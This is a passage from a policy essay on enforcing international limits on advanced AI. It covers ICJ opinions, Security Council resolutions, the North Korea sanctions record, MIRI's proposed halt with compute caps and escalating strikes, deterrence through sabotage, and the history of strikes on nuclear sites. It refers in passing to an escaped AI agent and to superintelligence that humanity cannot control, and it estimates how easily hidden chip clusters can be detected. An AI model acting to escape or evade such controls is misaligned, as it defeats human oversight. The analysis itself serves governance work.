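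An institution could supply part of the missing standard. If most governments with AI companies required tests for dangerous capabilities before release, a government that required none would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care. The United States might reply that it has opposed international AI rules from the start, since a state can be exempt from a customary rule if it persistently objected while the rule was forming. That defence is weaker when the duty to take reasonable care is already established and only the precautions expected under it are new.

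A state seeking compensation must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury, as Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* reports. With a developer's logs, a state may be able to link an escaped agent to the injury more clearly than any measurement could link one country's emissions to climate damage. The link would be much harder to prove if the attacker had used a copied open-weight model.

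States owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. Even a state that has suffered no harm can therefore demand that a breach stop. But no court can make the United States or China answer such a demand without its consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has not accepted it.

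The General Assembly could still request an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice, and no state could veto the request. The opinion would not be binding, although all 15 judges supported the court's climate opinion, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. The climate opinion took more than two years, so the Assembly should request one on AI well before it is needed.

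### What the Security Council can order

When states join the UN, they agree in Article 25 of its Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can therefore bind a government that has rejected every AI treaty. Under Chapter VII, once the Council determines that something threatens international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against it from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

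In April 2004 the Council used this power to write general law for every state. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology through a private network that reached Libya, Iran and North Korea. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mostly bind states, and several states had no law against such private dealing. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously, requires every UN member to:

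- give no support to private groups that try to obtain or use these weapons
- pass and enforce laws against such groups making, acquiring, moving or using them, and against anyone who assists or finances the attempt
- account for and guard the relevant materials, and control their export.

Governments also had six months to report what they had done. By April 2006, a year and a half after that deadline, 129 of 191 had sent a first report. All but about eight had done so by 2022, a good record for a UN reporting duty. Most of the states that reported late were small, with few officials and no weapons industry.

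The reports mainly show what laws exist. The committee that collects them has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls but doesn't define them, so a state can pass a model law, file its report and never check a laboratory. The record is generally weakest on biological materials, the area where AI is also most likely to help a private group.

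Resolution 1540 already applies to some uses of AI. Its export controls cover technology that could help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a treaty or national control list includes that technology. A government could add the weights of a dangerous model to its own list. But the drafters had smugglers and terrorists in mind. A company that carelessly publishes a model containing dangerous biological information is probably not "assisting" an attack it knows nothing about.

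A second resolution could close that gap by requiring every state to make developers test whether advanced models can help with biological weapons. The five permanent members might accept it, as they accepted Resolution 1540, because none of them wants terrorists to have a pathogen. Smaller states could resent 15 governments making law for 193. Pakistan raised that objection in 2004, although it then voted in favour.

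### North Korea after it left

The Council has gone much further against North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In January 2003 North Korea claimed it needed to wait only one more day, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended that notice a day before it would have taken effect. The other parties have never agreed on whether North Korea left lawfully.

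The IAEA reported the case to the Council that February, but China opposed sanctions. The Council imposed none until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested its first bomb. Resolution 1718 then banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries, and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty. The Council later made the sanctions much harsher, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped imports of refined oil. The Bank of Korea estimated that the country's exports fell by about 86% the next year.

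North Korea kept building nuclear weapons. It transferred fuel between ships at sea to avoid inspection, and it stole money online. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of that year North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more.

Sanctions may have slowed the programme, but they began only after North Korea had plutonium and a bomb that at least partly worked. Acting that late would be worse with AI, because the owner of a dangerous model can copy it. The Council also lost its unity when Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations. An outsider can sometimes hold out until a state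 that backed the sanctions needs something from it.

### When the leading AI states hold the veto

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and either can veto any Security Council decision. The Council therefore cannot force them to restrain their own laboratories. President Trump has said that the United States will not allow global regulation of AI, and he can use the veto to block it in the Council. A permanent member can also protect an ally, as Russia has done for North Korea.

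The Security Council remains useful against private groups, and against a small state that shelters companies fleeing regulation elsewhere if no permanent member would use its veto to protect that state. When a veto does block the Council, the General Assembly can only make recommendations. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, and the vetoing government is expected to explain its decision there. Binding the two leading AI powers would take an agreement that both want.

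### MIRI's proposal for a halt

The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other states would join later.

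The draft limits training by the number of computing operations it uses:

- up to 10²² operations, developers need no permission
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the run
- above 10²⁴, training is forbidden, as is further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum, and GPT-4 took about 20 times the maximum. People could still use models that already exist.

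To enforce the limits, members would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, which would let developers do more with the same chips.

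Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to outsiders. They would also make it illegal for their own citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, as MIRI explains in a separate post on non-parties. A researcher who moved to an outsider's laboratory would risk arrest on returning home.

If an outsider approached superintelligence anyway, members could take "Protective Actions". These would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, and could escalate to cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips or air strikes on its data centres. A state acting this way would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the government. It would not need permission first, since the Executive Council would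 review each action only afterwards.

A member could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. As a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, Scher and colleagues cite UN Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program.

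### Would partial membership be enough?

MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside the agreement could undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. Outsiders could also weaken a halt in subtler ways, by attracting researchers, hosting secret work for members and undercutting companies that pay for safety, and monitoring them costs money. MIRI proposes that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies control the narrow chip supply chain. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out, and members would offer supervised computing power to states that joined.

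Obliging or stopping an outsider depends first on the United States and China leading together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the delay might be a couple of years. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposal to the wartime alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose governments also distrusted one another. But the Soviet Union joined that alliance only after Germany had invaded it, and if Washington and Beijing need an equally plain threat before they cooperate, it may come too late.

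A more gradual route seems more likely. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the two governments begin with a joint promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then set up secure channels and announce large training runs to each other. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 roughly matches the second stage, but it does not commit either government to any limit.

Even a signed agreement would only partly solve the veto problem. Since the Executive Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own laboratories or a finding that it had cheated. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats.

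Success also depends on finding hidden projects. The table gives Scher and colleagues' views on how easily intelligence agencies could find clusters of different sizes. It also shows how long each cluster would need for training, assuming that one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
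|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |

An outsider with 1,000 hidden chips could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under two weeks. It could not come close to 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, in any useful time. Detection is therefore good enough only if dangerous models need enormous training runs.

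Whether they will depends on how fast training methods improve, and the proposal looks weakest on this point. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. But a December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the yearly factor might be as high as 60 when developers are catching up with a capability others have already reached. At that rate, the same fall would take less than 14 months, and 16 chips could then do the work in a week.

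Catching up is presumably easier than being first, but a halt would slow outsiders down by leaving them fewer new models to copy. Cutting them off from foreign researchers would slow them further. The agreement's technical staff could lower the limits immediately if methods improved, but an outsider that had ignored the old limits would ignore the new ones too. A partial coalition could probably hold for a few years. For a halt to last the decades that MIRI wants, either almost everyone would have to join or methods would have to stop improving.

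### Deterrence without a treaty

Governments could also threaten one another's AI projects without any agreement between them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and each government would hold back because it knew this. The rivals might first spy on the project, then covertly corrupt its training runs, then attack its data centres or power supply with malware, and finally bomb them.

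The scheme is attractive for dealing with outsiders because nobody has to join it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that large data centres are already vulnerable and that something like this standoff exists by default. To make it more stable, they propose that governments spell out which acts would lead to which attacks, and that data centres be built far from cities. They would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

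Deterrence works only if a rival can see a project approaching the forbidden line, and nobody has agreed where that line is. AI progress is gradual and much of it happens in software, so it is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. A state that expects sabotage may also hide its chips underground or spread them across many small sites. MIRI objects that some leaders may want superintelligence too badly for any threat to deter them, so it proposes making the work physically impossible. But its draft relies on much the same threats as a last resort, and it needs a treaty between rivals before it can start. Threatening sabotage is easier to begin, but it doesn't stop both sides from advancing together towards a system that neither can control.

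### Objections to enforcement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States would obey an AI agreement because its courts enforce treaties, while China would cheat. China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else. They also consider verification almost impossible, since one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (An AI model wrote most of the section containing that argument, according to their footnote, which doesn't make it wrong.)

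The argument about verification is strong against rules on how people use a model, but weaker against limits on training, because inspectors would count chips and check what kind of work they were doing. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe the machines that print chips as a chokepoint, though they add that someone has to enforce controls at such chokepoints. The worry that one side will comply while the other does not is reasonable, and the best answer is to lift restrictions in stages, each only after the other side has verifiably done its part.

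Legality is a harder problem for MIRI's draft. The UN Charter forbids force except with the Council's approval or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend this to an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack. The draft claims a right of pre-emptive self-defence, and its members promise not to treat measured strikes as aggression. That promise would not bind a non-party, which would keep all its Charter rights, including self-defence. Under Article 103, the Charter also overrides any conflicting treaty. MIRI replies that frightened governments will act regardless of the law, so it is better to agree on limits beforehand. This is a fair argument for setting limits, but it doesn't make the strikes lawful.

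A strike could also be based on wrong intelligence, or start a war. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence about a secret project has a 50% chance of being right, such a project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a strike has a 60% chance of stopping it. The strike then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If it has more than a 3% chance of starting an equally catastrophic war, it increases the overall risk. It is hard to be confident that the chance of war would be below 3% if the target were a nuclear-armed state.

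Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option for future chips. Manufacturers could build in locks that need regular approval from several governments, so that if a state left the agreement, its chips would switch off. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that ideal versions of these locks would take two to five years to develop. An outsider with its own chip factories would leave the locks out.

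Finally, most of the world would have little say. The Executive Council could amend the agreement for all members, while other states could only send it recommendations. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as faster and a better reflection of who holds power, and they expect the council to grow. That defence will not do much to reassure governments that already resent the privileges the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five nuclear powers. At a minimum, a few states without frontier laboratories should see the evidence before any strike and be free to publish a dissent.

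### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

MIRI points to Iran as a precedent for stopping a dangerous programme by force. Governments have attacked nuclear sites several times, with mixed results.

| Target | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israeli air strike, June 1981 | Destroyed the reactor, but Iraq began a larger secret programme |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Israeli air strike, September 2007 | Destroyed the reactor, with no known attempt to rebuild it |
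| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Stuxnet malware, reportedly American and Israeli, around 2010 | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Severe damage, but inspectors lost track of highly enriched uranium |

The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme.

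Israel's strike on Syria's reactor is the best case for using force. Syria had one reactor, built in secret with North Korean help, and could not easily replace it. Israel also said nothing publicly about the strike for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government deny that it had lost anything that called for retaliation.

Iran's nuclear program had many sites and thousands of trained people. American estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed it ranged from a few months to about two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the attackers lost much of their best information about what Iran would do during the delay. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

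All three countries were parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they were attacked. No state seems to have destroyed a non-party's nuclear programme to prevent it from getting the bomb. Iraq probably came closest when it fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in February 1991, but they missed, and the attack was part of a wider war. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, before the treaty existed, but decided against it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and nobody stopped them from getting the bomb. There is therefore almost no evidence that force works against non-parties, the states MIRI's draft most needs to stop.

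Bombing an AI project's data centre would destroy chips that an embargoed state could not easily replace, but it would not destroy copies of the model weights stored elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge.

The nuclear record may also discourage outsiders from disclosing their facilities. Scher and colleagues say one benefit of gathering chips in declared facilities is that members could disable them more easily. A suspicious government may therefore fear that declaring its data centres would give members a list of targets. India and Pakistan have partly addressed a similar problem through an agreement, in force since 1991, under which they exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January and promise not to attack them. An AI institution could make an outsider the same promise for each data centre it declares, as long as inspectors can confirm that nobody is training a forbidden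 model there.
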